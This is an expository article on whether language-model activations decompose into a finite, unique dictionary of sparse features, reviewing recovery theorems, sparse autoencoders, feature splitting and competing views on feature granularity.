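# Do Language-Model Activations Have a Finite Ground-Truth Dictionary of Features?

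## The fixed dictionary that recovery proofs assume

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each of its many layers, the network computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. All activations at a given layer have the same number of entries, usually hundreds or thousands, so each can be thought of as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Later layers compute their results from these activations, so anyone studying what information the network has extracted from a text has to look for it there.

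A single neuron, meaning one entry of an activation, is a poor guide to what a network represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is Korean") than it has neurons, and that each feature has its own direction, which spans many neurons. An activation would then be a sum of a few directions from a long list, and interpreting the network would mean finding that list, which researchers call a dictionary. Some algorithms provably find such a dictionary, but the proofs assume that it exists and has a definite number of entries. Researchers disagree about whether this assumption holds for real language models.

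### Sums of a few directions

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries. The dictionary model holds that

$$x = Az = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m .$$

Each $a_i$ is a vector of length one, called an atom, and the atoms are the columns of the matrix $A$. The coefficient $z_i$ measures how strongly atom $i$ is present, and at most $k$ of the $m$ coefficients are nonzero on any one input. The number of atoms $m$ may be far larger than $n$, so the model constrains the data only because $k$ is small.

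The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three atoms in a plane ($n = 2$), at 120 degrees to one another: $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $a_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The activation $(2, 0)$ has inner products 2, −1 and −1 with these atoms. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct coefficients, 2, 0 and 0, since $(2, 0) = 2a_1$. Three features fit into two dimensions without loss as long as only one is active at a time and coefficients are never negative.

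Recovery here depends entirely on sparsity. If all three atoms are active with equal strength, they sum to zero, and the activation is the same as for an input with no features. Even two active atoms can be ambiguous when coefficients may be negative. The point $(1.5, 0.87)$ equals both $2a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_3$, so the point alone doesn't determine which pair produced it.

So far the atoms were given, but an interpretability researcher has only the activations and must find both $A$ and $z$, a problem known as dictionary learning. The geometry of the activations can make this possible. For example, if four atoms are in general position in three-dimensional space and two are active on each input, every activation lies on one of six planes through the origin, one for each pair of atoms. Three planes meet along the line through each atom, and no three meet along any other line. With enough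 data, the planes can be identified and the atoms found from these lines, even though there are more atoms than dimensions.

### What a recovery theorem needs

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) uses this kind of reasoning to give an algorithm with a guarantee. Its theorem, which is typical of its kind, places one condition on the dictionary and two on the coefficients.

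The dictionary must be incoherent, meaning that its atoms are nearly perpendicular. In the formal definition, $A$ is $\mu$-incoherent if every pair of different atoms satisfies

$$\langle a_i, a_j \rangle \le \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and it counts as incoherent without qualification if $\mu$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. With $n = 4{,}096$ and $\mu = 4$, for example, two atoms may overlap by at most 1/16, an angle of about 86 degrees. This is less demanding than it sounds, because high-dimensional space has a great deal of room: a dictionary chosen at random is almost certainly incoherent, even with $n^{100}$ atoms.

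The coefficients must be sparse. In the simplest version of the theorem

$$k \le c \,\min\!\left(m^{2/5},\ \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\mu \log n}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. They must also be well spread. Each atom is active with a probability of order $k/m$, its non-zero coefficients average zero and stay away from zero in size, and given which atoms are active their strengths are independent. No three atoms may appear together more often than a constant factor above what chance would produce.

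Under these conditions the algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, returns a dictionary in which every column is within $\varepsilon$ of a true atom, up to order and sign. No method could determine the order or signs, because swapping two atoms along with their coefficients, or flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficient, leaves $Az$ unchanged.

The algorithm first computes inner products between pairs of activations. Atoms are nearly perpendicular, so two activations that share no atom have a small inner product, and a large inner product is a sign of a shared atom. The algorithm then links all pairs with large inner products. The activations that contain a given atom form a large cluster, and each activation belongs to one cluster per active atom. Within a cluster, the activations vary most along the shared atom, which gives a first estimate of its direction.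 Repeated averaging makes the estimate more accurate.

There is one cluster per atom. More data makes the clusters bigger and the estimates better, but it does not make new clusters. The sample requirement reflects this, since without noise it is of the order of

$$\frac{m^2}{k^2}\log m + mk^2\log m + m\log m\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here the number of atoms, $m$, is a property of the source, fixed before sampling, and it determines how much data the algorithm needs.

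Language models meet these conditions badly. The sparsity bound is asymptotic, and at realistic sizes it is severe. For $n = 4{,}096$ and $\mu = 4$, $\sqrt{n}/(\mu \log n)$ is about 2, before the constant, while researchers who decompose real activations typically work with dozens of active directions. A deeper problem is that features co-occur. A text about John Coltrane is also about jazz and music, so if one text in a hundred concerns music and one in a thousand concerns jazz, the three features appear together 100,000 times as often as they would if they were independent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, points out that classical results fix the dictionary up to relabelling and rescaling when the coefficients are exactly sparse and well spread, but that a network's features co-occur. Incoherence is also doubtful. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside*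 (2026) calls high overlap between directions "likely unavoidable" in large language models.

Arora, Ge and Moitra prove a second theorem that drops the zero-average assumption and allows more co-occurrence, but it restricts $k$ to roughly the fourth root of $n$, which is 8 for $n = 4{,}096$. Researchers can also change the model to fit the assumptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes fine-tuning the language model while pushing the directions of its dictionary towards right angles, which can make the decomposition unique, but for the altered model rather than the original.

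A dictionary may still exist if one of these assumptions fails, but the theorems would no longer guarantee that its atoms can be found. The theorems are also not evidence that a dictionary exists, because they assume one. Even the broader uniqueness theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which also covers rival dictionaries of other sizes, assumes a sparse dictionary.

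### Sparse autoencoders and their width

In practice researchers mostly look for the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active hidden units. Its hidden units are called latents here, to keep them apart from the atoms they may or may not match. Bricken and colleagues define the encoder and the decoder as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

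The encoder subtracts an offset $b_d$ from the activation, multiplies by a matrix $W_e$, adds a second offset $b_e$ and replaces every negative result with zero, which is what ReLU does. The outcome $f$ lists how active each latent is. The decoder then adds up the columns of $W_d$, each weighted by the activity of its latent. These columns have length one and take the place of the atoms, while $f$ takes the place of $z$. Training minimises the average over the data of

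$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the latent activities multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the experimenter picks. In the plane with three atoms, $2a_1$ and $3a_1 + a_2 + a_3$ are the same point, but the activities sum to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which uses a single atom. The columns need a set length because the SAE could otherwise lengthen them and shrink its activities, which would reduce the penalty without making the activities any sparser. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and instead keeps only the $k$ most active latents on each input.

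Bricken and colleagues knew that an SAE is a weaker method than the classical algorithms. They chose it because it scales to very large datasets (they trained on 8 billion activations) and because they worried that stronger methods might extract features that the network itself cannot access. The theorem above does not apply to SAEs, and the theory that does exist, which Shi and colleagues review, is mixed. Chen and colleagues prove recovery for one SAE variant under a specific model of how activations arise, but Cui and colleagues find, in the cases they can solve exactly, that the best SAE matches the true features only under stringent sparsity.

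The theorem treats $m$ as a property of the data, but in an SAE the corresponding number is the width, or number of latents, which the experimenter chooses before training. Training then fits the activations as well as it can at that width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on one layer of 512 neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on a single layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. The mean squared error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. These results don't identify a width at which to stop.

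### The base64 latents and the "true features"

The dispute arose from what happens as an SAE's width grows. Base64 encodes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols, and such strings are common on web pages and in code. In the SAE of width 512, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. At width 4,096 they found three latents that together covered the same tokens, and at 16,384 they found many more. This replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones as the width increases is called feature splitting.

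Of the three narrower latents, one responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. These two predict similar next tokens, except that the digit latent gives far less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Two digits in a row would have merged into a single token, so a token with one digit is a sign that something other than a digit follows. The third latent responds to base64 that encodes readable characters, which they discovered only after decoding the strings that activated it most strongly. Someone listing features in advance would probably not have thought of that one, which suggests that the finer latents reflect distinctions the network makes.

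The splitting does not form a tidy tree, because latents at one width can merge as well as divide at the next. In the same study, this happened in a group of latents for mathematical and scientific prose.

From these observations they conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features", which they called the "true features", that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's size were unlimited. In this picture, many of the true features sit in tight clusters of similar directions. A narrow SAE has too few latents to represent each feature separately, so it returns one latent that covers the whole cluster. If that is right, the choice of width matters less than it might seem, since every SAE describes the same features at higher or lower resolution.

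The conjecture is looser than its later reputation. It does not say that the idealised set is finite, although the paper elsewhere describes the strong version of the hypothesis as a "finite, discrete set of features in superposition". The paper also leaves open whether networks are composed of features at all or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. It allows that some features may be curved surfaces that finitely many directions cannot uniquely describe, that this could be why splitting continues, and that the question of the correct number of features "may not be well-posed".

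### When "finite" says something

Any finite set of activations has a finite dictionary that reproduces it exactly, so showing that one exists establishes little. Given $N$ nonzero activations, we can scale each to length one, use the result as an atom, and use the original length as its coefficient. This dictionary has $N$ atoms and reproduces all the data with one active atom per input, the fewest possible. But it is useless, because the next activation will generally need another atom, so the dictionary grows as fast as the dataset.

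Computer arithmetic also makes the set of possible activations finite, but only in a trivial sense. A network stores each number in a limited number of bits, so at 16 bits per number, an activation of 512 numbers has at most $2^{8192}$ possible values. More generally, Shi and colleagues show that if each of an activation's $n$ entries lies between $-R$ and $R$, and differences smaller than $\delta$ do not register, there are at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^n$ distinguishable activations. A list of them all could be called a dictionary, but its finiteness would not distinguish a network built from discrete atoms from one that represents continuous quantities, since even a circle has finitely many points in the same arithmetic.

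Suppose the activations fill a circle of radius one, only one latent may be active at a time, and the dictionary only has to approximate each point. Then 32 evenly spaced directions reproduce every point to within 0.1, and 315 reproduce every point to within 0.01. A finite dictionary exists for each tolerance, but its size depends on the tolerance.

A dictionary of constant size is just as easy to get if we give up sparsity. The $n$ coordinate axes exactly reproduce every activation in any dataset if all $n$ of them may be active at once.

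To exclude all of these, the substantive claim must be that a given layer of a given network has one sparsely used dictionary, whose size doesn't depend on how much data the researcher collects or how wide an SAE they train. This dictionary must be what Leask and colleagues call canonical, meaning that its set of units is unique, complete and irreducible (they also say "atomic"). Each of these properties suggests an experiment.

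*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and coefficients, apart from order and sign. Two runs that reconstruct the activations equally well from unrelated directions would be evidence against this kind of uniqueness.

If a complete dictionary exists, then once an SAE has a latent for every atom, any latents added by widening it should stay inactive or duplicate others, and the error on fresh data should stop falling. If every increase in width instead adds latents that carry new information, either there are more atoms than latents in the widest SAE yet tried, or there is no complete list.

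Irreducibility rules out entries that are combinations of other entries. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six directions are enough, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. Nine directions are also enough, one for each combination such as "blue square", with one active at a time. The sparsity penalty tends to favour the nine, even though "blue square" is only "blue" and "square" combined. A wide SAE could therefore learn a stable, complete dictionary that lacks the basic parts.

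These experiments test both the network and the SAE. An SAE can miss a canonical dictionary that does exist, either because training ended in a poor solution or because the penalty rewarded the wrong one. An SAE narrower than the true dictionary will also look incomplete, so failure at one width is weak evidence against atoms, and results across a large range of widths are stronger evidence. Leask and colleagues found evidence against canonical SAE latents but say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

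There are four candidate answers. Peng and colleagues argue that language-model representations have a finite set of atoms, and that wider SAEs, at a suitable sparsity, recover more of them, starting with the most common. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs of different widths offer different granularities, none of them the correct one, and that researchers should choose a width to suit the task. A third answer is that some of the basic units are feature manifolds, which are continuous curved sets of activations. On this view, an SAE covers a manifold with many latents that each respond to a small patch of it. Shi and colleagues discuss this answer with reference to experiments by Bhalla and colleagues on the model Llama-3.1-8B. The fourth answer is that the network's own neurons form the dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) support this answer in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse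 in the Neuron Basis*, where they report that the neurons of a language model's MLP layers, which transform each token's activation separately, are as sparse a basis for features as SAE latents.

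## The case for a finite set of atoms

Peng and colleagues make the most developed case for atoms. They state the hypothesis as a postulate, prove what follows from it, and derive predictions that researchers can check with SAEs. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, the common view that a model stores features as directions and adds them together. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng split this hypothesis into the claim that activations represent features linearly and the claim that later layers can read them linearly. The newer theory keeps the first claim but weakens the second, assuming only that some function, linear or not, can recover the features from the activation. For example, the activation for the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" should be enough to work out that the text is about tennis,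 names both players and describes a decisive win in England.

### The postulate

Let $f(x)$ be the activation, with $n$ entries, that the model computes for a text $x$. An $(m, k, \gamma)$-dictionary consists of a matrix $B$ with $m$ columns of length one and a function $u$ that gives every text $m$ coefficients, none of them negative and at most $k$ of them nonzero. Peng and colleagues call $k$ the description length. The columns must also satisfy

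$$\|Bv\|_2 \ge \gamma\,\|v\|_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries},$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

This inequality, the lower restricted isometry property, ensures that an activation determines its coefficients. If two coefficient vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $B$ would map it to zero. The inequality then forces the difference to be zero. Three atoms at 120 degrees in a plane satisfy the condition for $k = 1$, with $\gamma$ up to 0.71, but not for $k = 2$, because the three atoms sum to zero. The condition is mild in high dimensions, since for fixed $k$ and $\gamma$, random directions satisfy it with high probability once $n$ exceeds some multiple of $\log m$.

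The condition also makes the list finite, because it keeps any two columns at least $\gamma\sqrt{2}$ apart, and at most $(1 + \sqrt{2}/\gamma)^n$ unit vectors can be that far apart from one another. A continuous curve of directions contains pairs that are arbitrarily close, so such a dictionary could not include one. However, the limit is too large to matter in practice. It is about $10^{2388}$ for $n = 4{,}096$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

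The postulate is that there is an $(M, K, \gamma)$-dictionary $A, z$ such that

$$f(x) = Az(x) \quad \text{for every text } x.$$

The columns of $A$ are the atoms. Capital $M$ and $K$ describe the atoms, while $m$ and $k$ describe any other dictionary, such as the one an SAE learns.

### Why an efficient dictionary is unique

The uniqueness theorem needs varied inputs. For any $K$ atoms, the coefficients of all texts that activate no other atoms form a set of points in a $K$-dimensional space. If no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all these points, and this is true for every choice of $K$ atoms, then $z$ is $K$-rich, as the theorem requires. This means that every combination of $K$ atoms must occur, and their strengths must vary in all $K$ dimensions.

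A rival dictionary counts as efficient if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It has the same size and description length as the atomic dictionary ($m = M$ and $k = K$).
- It has a shorter description length ($k < K$), whatever its size.
- It is smaller and has less than twice the description length ($m < M$ and $k < 2K$).

Theorem 1 states that if $z$ is $K$-rich, any efficient dictionary that reproduces $f(x)$ exactly for every text is the atomic dictionary, up to the order of its columns. The atomic dictionary has size $M$ and description length $K$, so the theorem leaves these possibilities for an exact rival:

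| Description length | $m < M$ | $m = M$ | $m > M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k < K$ | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| $k = K$ | impossible | only the atoms | not covered |
| $K < k < 2K$ | impossible | not covered | not covered |
| $k \ge 2K$ | not covered | not covered | not covered |

An exact dictionary with fewer columns than there are atoms therefore needs at least twice the description length. The simplest way to save a column is to delete one atom and rebuild it from the others. Any $2K$ atoms are linearly independent, so rebuilding it takes at least $2K$ of the others, which is where the factor of two comes from.

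A smaller dictionary could also contain newly invented directions. Peng and colleagues explain why these don't help by comparing a dictionary to the vocabulary of a language. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every morning might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves an entry and shortens the description of that view. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need "sidewalktree" and a second invented word, "nosidewalk". These two words take up as many entries as "tree" and "sidewalk", and they make descriptions longer. Peng and colleagues also point to Swadesh lists, which collect concepts such as "five", "knee" and "river" that nearly all languages have words for. This is weaker support, since languages may share these words because people everywhere have knees and most have seen a river.

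The proof starts with a covering argument. For any $K$ atoms, the texts that use only those atoms have activations in a $K$-dimensional subspace, and the rival dictionary describes each activation with at most $k$ columns. There are finitely many ways to choose $k$ columns, so by richness one of these choices must span the whole subspace. Fewer than $K$ columns cannot span $K$ dimensions, which rules out $k < K$.

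If $m = M$ and $k = K$, the chosen columns span the same subspace as the atoms. If two sets of atoms share one atom, their subspaces meet in the line through that atom. The spans of the matching sets of columns must meet in the same line, so one of the columns lies on it. This generalizes the three-dimensional case, where atoms lie along the lines in which planes intersect.

The case $m < M$ needs a matching argument. Suppose that $k$ is less than $2K$, and link each atom to the columns that the rival dictionary uses to rebuild it. The links have two properties:

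- Any group of up to $2K$ atoms has links to at least as many columns as it has members, because its atoms are linearly independent.
- Any group of up to $K$ atoms has links to fewer than $2K$ columns, because by the covering argument some $k$ columns span the whole group.

By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matchings, every atom can have its own column if every group of atoms has links to at least as many columns as it has atoms. Suppose some group fails this test, and take the smallest one that does. It has at least $2K + 1$ atoms and links to exactly one fewer column than it has atoms. If we set aside one atom from this group, each of the others in the group can have its own column.

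Peng and colleagues use this pairing to join the group's atoms into a tree. Each branch connects two atoms that share a column, and no two branches use the same column. A piece of the tree with $2K + 1$ atoms has $2K$ branches. We can colour its atoms black and white so that every branch has one end of each colour. The rarer colour has at most $K$ atoms, but every branch ends at one of them, so together they link to at least $2K$ columns, which contradicts the second property. Every atom therefore has its own column, and $m$ cannot be less than $M$.

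For atoms in random directions, a smaller dictionary costs far more than a factor of two. Peng and colleagues give a new proof of a result by Sitharam and colleagues, by which almost every choice of atoms forces an exact dictionary with more than $n$ columns to satisfy

$$k \ge 1 + (n-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}.$$

With $n = 4{,}096$, a dictionary with 10% fewer columns than atoms would need at least 411 active columns on some texts, however small $K$ is. The proof compares degrees of freedom. Specifying the atoms takes $M(n-1)$ numbers, while the smaller dictionary has $m(n-1)$ numbers for its columns and at most $M(k-1)$ for combining them into atoms. If the smaller dictionary's total is less than $M(n-1)$, almost no set of atoms can be built from it. But a trained network's directions are not random, so a particular model could be an exception.

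Theorem 1 depends heavily on richness. Leask and colleagues' example of colours and shapes isn't rich, so the theorem doesn't rule out a dictionary of nine combinations such as "blue square", which has a shorter description length than the six basic directions. If "blue" and "square" each have a fixed strength, all blue squares produce the same activation, and one direction is enough. If their strengths varied independently, blue squares would fill part of a plane, which no single direction could cover. The theorem therefore excludes compositions only when strengths vary, and it is doubtful that they do for features that are simply on or off.

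Richness also requires combinations that rarely or never occur, such as texts about John Coltrane that are not about music. Strictly speaking, no real network is rich if $K$ is at least 2, because computer arithmetic allows only finitely many activations, and finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines.

### Older theorems and larger dictionaries

Earlier uniqueness theorems require a finite amount of data instead of richness, but most assume that the dictionary's size and sparsity are known. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved uniqueness from $(K+1)\binom{M}{K}$ samples, or $K + 1$ for each possible set of active atoms. Their theorem also places conditions on the alternative dictionary and its coefficients. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed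 those conditions, so any dictionary of the right size and sparsity that reproduces the data must be the original.

For 4,096 atoms with 8 active, the formula gives a sample size of about $2 \times 10^{25}$. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with much less data than their bounds specify. Peng and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on about a billion simulated examples with the same values of $M$ and $K$.

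*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends uniqueness to noisy data, where the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to the reconstruction error. It also shows that the data need not contain every combination of atoms. For example, if the atoms are arranged in a circle, sufficient samples from each run of $K$ neighbours are enough. There are $M$ such combinations, far fewer than richness requires.

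Their work also bears on a gap in Theorem 1, which does not cover dictionaries that have the same description length but more columns than there are atoms. An SAE wider than the true dictionary could be one. If the larger dictionary satisfies the lower restricted isometry property, the argument about intersecting subspaces still holds, so every atom must be one of its columns. Since coefficients are unique, the extra columns are never active.

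But SAE training doesn't enforce that property, and without it, other dictionaries that fit equally well are easy to build. With $K = 2$, we can replace each pair of atoms with two new directions in their plane, just outside the wedge between them. The resulting dictionary has $M(M-1)$ columns, uses two at a time and reproduces every activation exactly, but need not contain any of the atoms. There is also no known efficient way to check for this problem in general. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that even testing whether all sets of $2k$ columns are linearly independent is NP-hard.

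Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem covers this situation because its only condition on the rival dictionary is a limit on its size. Suppose the data include enough samples from a collection of $K$-atom sets, in which every atom belongs to $r$ sets and is the only atom that those sets have in common. An exact dictionary with $m$ columns then contains at least

$$M - (r-1)(m-M)$$

of the atoms, provided that $m(r-1) < Mr$. For instance, 1,024 atoms can form a 32-by-32 grid whose rows and columns are the sets, so that $K = 32$ and $r = 2$. Any exact dictionary with 1,536 columns must contain at least 512 atoms. At 2,048 columns the guarantee runs out. Making an SAE somewhat too wide therefore preserves many atoms, but making it much too wide might not.

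### Dictionaries that are too small

A language model may have far more atoms than any SAE has latents, so Peng and colleagues also study dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of texts in which atom $i$ is active. The tail mass $T(m)$ is the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the $m$ most common. Consider a dictionary with $m$ columns, at most $K$ of them active, whose average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. By Theorem 2, which they call the recovery principle, this dictionary recovers every atom for which

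$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

An atom is recovered if one of the learned directions is nearly parallel to it and one of the latents, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same texts. The F1 score measures this overlap by combining the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the atom's texts on which the latent fires. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match must be and on $K$, among other things, but not on $m$ or $M$.

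The theorem requires every text to have exactly $K$ active atoms. When one atom is active, any other atom must be inactive at least some fixed fraction of the time, because nothing could separate two atoms that always appeared together. The strengths of the active atoms must also cover every combination of values between 0 and 1, with no combination too rare or too common.

The proof compares average squared errors. A dictionary that keeps the $m$ most common atoms and drops the rest has an error of at most $K\,T(m)$, and the learned dictionary's error can be larger only by a constant factor. A dictionary that misses atom $i$ has an error of at least a constant times $p_i$, so if $p_i$ is large enough compared with $T(m)$, the learned dictionary cannot have missed atom $i$.

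The hard part is showing that a dictionary missing an atom does that much worse. A large dictionary might approximate $K$ atoms with many sets of latents, each working on a small patch of the subspace. Peng and colleagues rule this out with the lower restricted isometry property, which implies that nearby activations have similar coefficients. A latent that is strongly active at one point therefore stays active in a small ball around it. They find one such latent, shrink the ball, find another, and repeat until the same $K$ latents describe every point in a ball. These latents must span nearly the same subspace as the atoms, and intersecting such subspaces isolates the individual atoms.

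The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose that frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, so that the $i$-th most common atom has frequency proportional to $1/i^2$. The tail mass is then roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{i^2} \ge \frac{C}{m}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad i \le \sqrt{m/C}.$$

The widest SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained have 131,072 latents, so the guarantee is on the order of $\sqrt{131{,}072} \approx 362$ atoms, or 0.3% of the latents. Doubling that number takes an SAE four times as wide. For other exponents $\alpha$ above 1, the number grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the number of latents.

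Even 362 is an overestimate, because it assumes $C = 1$. The constants in the proof make $C$ larger than $10^{217}$ when $K = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. With $C$ that large, the square-root formula guarantees no atoms at any width anyone could build, unless the SAE has room for every atom and so has zero tail mass. Theorem 2 therefore supports the idea that common atoms come first, but researchers can't use it to predict how many to expect.

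Peng and colleagues say the bound is probably not tight, and the SAEs in their simulations recovered a much larger share of the atoms. They built 512-dimensional data from 4,096 known atoms, with 8 active at a time, and trained SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 latents. With a power-law exponent of 1.6, between 94% and 96% of latents had a match in every wider SAE, judged by when they fired. At the theorem's growth rate, an SAE with 2,048 latents would recover about 17 atoms.

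Theorem 2 assumes that the SAE uses the true sparsity $K$, which nobody knows for a real model. Peng and colleagues also tested this assumption in their simulations. They tried values of $k$ from 1 to 32 and found that $k$ did not have to match the true value of 8 exactly. When $k$ was much too small, many latents kept their directions in wider SAEs but fired on different inputs. The theorem also uses the same $K$ at every width, whereas their main SAEs on real models use 32 active latents at the smallest widths and 128 at the largest. They repeated the experiments with 128 at every width.

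Another difficulty is that the postulate has no error term. The proof covers an atom only if the dictionary's error is small compared with the atom's frequency. If part of each activation is not a sum of atoms, some error remains at every width, and the proof does not cover atoms below a certain frequency. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows for noise, but only for dictionaries with at least as many columns as atoms.

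The theorem also lets any function choose the coefficients, while an SAE has only its simple encoder. Shi and colleagues explain that a purely linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in $k$ to recover every combination of $k$ active features, while methods that search for a sparse solution need a number roughly proportional to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. An SAE's error could therefore be higher than the near-optimal error that the theorem assumes.

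### Parent and child features

Theorem 2 does not apply to hierarchies. If every jazz text is also a music text, then "music" is never absent when "jazz" is active, which violates regularity. Theorem 3 covers a simple version of this case. The atoms form families of one parent and two children, and whenever a family is active, its parent is active together with exactly one child. Each child must appear in at least some fixed share of its family's texts. If $p_i$ is now the frequency of family $i$, and $T$ is the tail mass of families, the dictionary recovers the firing patterns of all three members when

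$$p_i \ge C\,T\!\left(\left\lfloor \frac{m}{3} \right\rfloor\right).$$

The width is divided by three because each family needs three latents.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the dictionary recovers the directions, because they are no longer unique. If atom $j$ is active only when its parent $i$ is, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

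Both sides describe the same activation with two nonnegative coefficients, and both coefficients are nonzero on the same texts as before. A dictionary could therefore represent jazz with the direction "jazz minus some music" and increase the music coefficient to compensate. If the parent and child atoms are perpendicular and $\lambda = 1$, the new child direction is 45 degrees away from the original. Thus, for hierarchical atoms, only the list of when each feature is active is unique.

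Even that depends on how strongly the parent and child are active. Theorem 3 assumes that a child is sometimes more strongly active than its parent, which rules out negative values of $\lambda$. If parent and child always had equal strength, $\lambda = -1$ would give another exact description, in which the parent is inactive whenever the child is active and a single direction for "music plus jazz" represents both.

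The families in Theorem 3 are also simpler than real ones. A parent never appears without a child, and there are only two levels, whereas a real family can have three, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. Peng and colleagues say the result extends to more than two children.

### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a computer proof checker, so the remaining uncertainty is whether language models satisfy the theorems' assumptions. They acknowledge that Theorem 1's conclusion is so strong that it could count against the linear representation hypothesis. They therefore derive three predictions to test on real models.

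The predictions do not come with useful numbers. Since $C$ is so large, the theorems would be compatible with very few matching latents, and the expectation of many comes from simulations in which the atoms exist by design. $C$ also doesn't depend on $M$, so the predictions would be the same for a million atoms as for a trillion. With these limits, the predictions are:

- **Persistence across width.** Many latents in a narrow SAE should have a match in every wider SAE trained on the same data. These persistent latents would correspond to the most common atoms.
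- **Overlap across data.** SAEs trained on different collections of text should share latents for the atoms that are common in both.
- **Joint recovery of parents and children.** A sufficiently wide SAE should have latents for both broad and narrow features. A broad latent that splits as the width grows should therefore return at a larger width. Peng and colleagues attribute the stage in between to "molecules", which are latents that combine several atoms.

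## The case that features depend on the chosen resolution

Peng and colleagues expect wider SAEs to add more atoms to those that narrower SAEs have found. Leask and colleagues instead think that each width gives a different resolution, and that none is right for every purpose. They reached this view after swapping latents between SAEs of different widths and breaking latents down into combinations of other latents.

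Their tests show that the best width can vary. They took eight labelled datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews or identifying the language of a text, and tried to predict the labels from a single latent of a GPT-2 SAE. The effect of width on accuracy differed between datasets. In another test, they switched off the latents most relevant to one class and checked whether a classifier for that class lost accuracy while classifiers for other classes did not. Narrower SAEs generally scored higher on this test.

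These results are a practical reason to try several widths, but they are not evidence against atoms. Even if atoms exist, the best width would still depend on the task, because a narrow SAE will lack the rare atoms and a wide SAE may have split the common ones. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't provide a rule for choosing a width.

### Six parts or nine combinations

A more basic argument is that the activations themselves may not determine the grain. The example of three colours and three shapes, which Leask and colleagues took from Smith's essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), shows why. Suppose that each colour has a direction $c_i$ and each shape a direction $s_j$, and that all six directions are perpendicular and have length one. A coloured shape then produces the activation

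$$x = c_i + s_j = \sqrt{2}\,d_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } d_{ij} = \frac{c_i + s_j}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

One dictionary contains the six parts, and the other contains the nine combinations $d_{ij}$.

| | Six parts | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active directions per input | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activities | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, so no amount of data can separate them by reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty is lower for the dictionary of combinations, whether it counts active latents or adds up their activities. The difference in dictionary size grows quickly. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, a dictionary of parts has 30 entries, while a dictionary of combinations has 1,000.

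Even the six parts are not unique. We can add any vector $t$ to every colour and subtract it from every shape, since $(c_i + t) + (s_j - t) = c_i + s_j$. The data therefore determine the difference between blue and red, but not the direction of blue.

Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Smith challenges the idea that a model's whole computation consists of operations on linear directions that each represent a simple concept, and doubts that concepts have a natural size. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should represent "greyhound" with a separate feature or as a variation of "dog".

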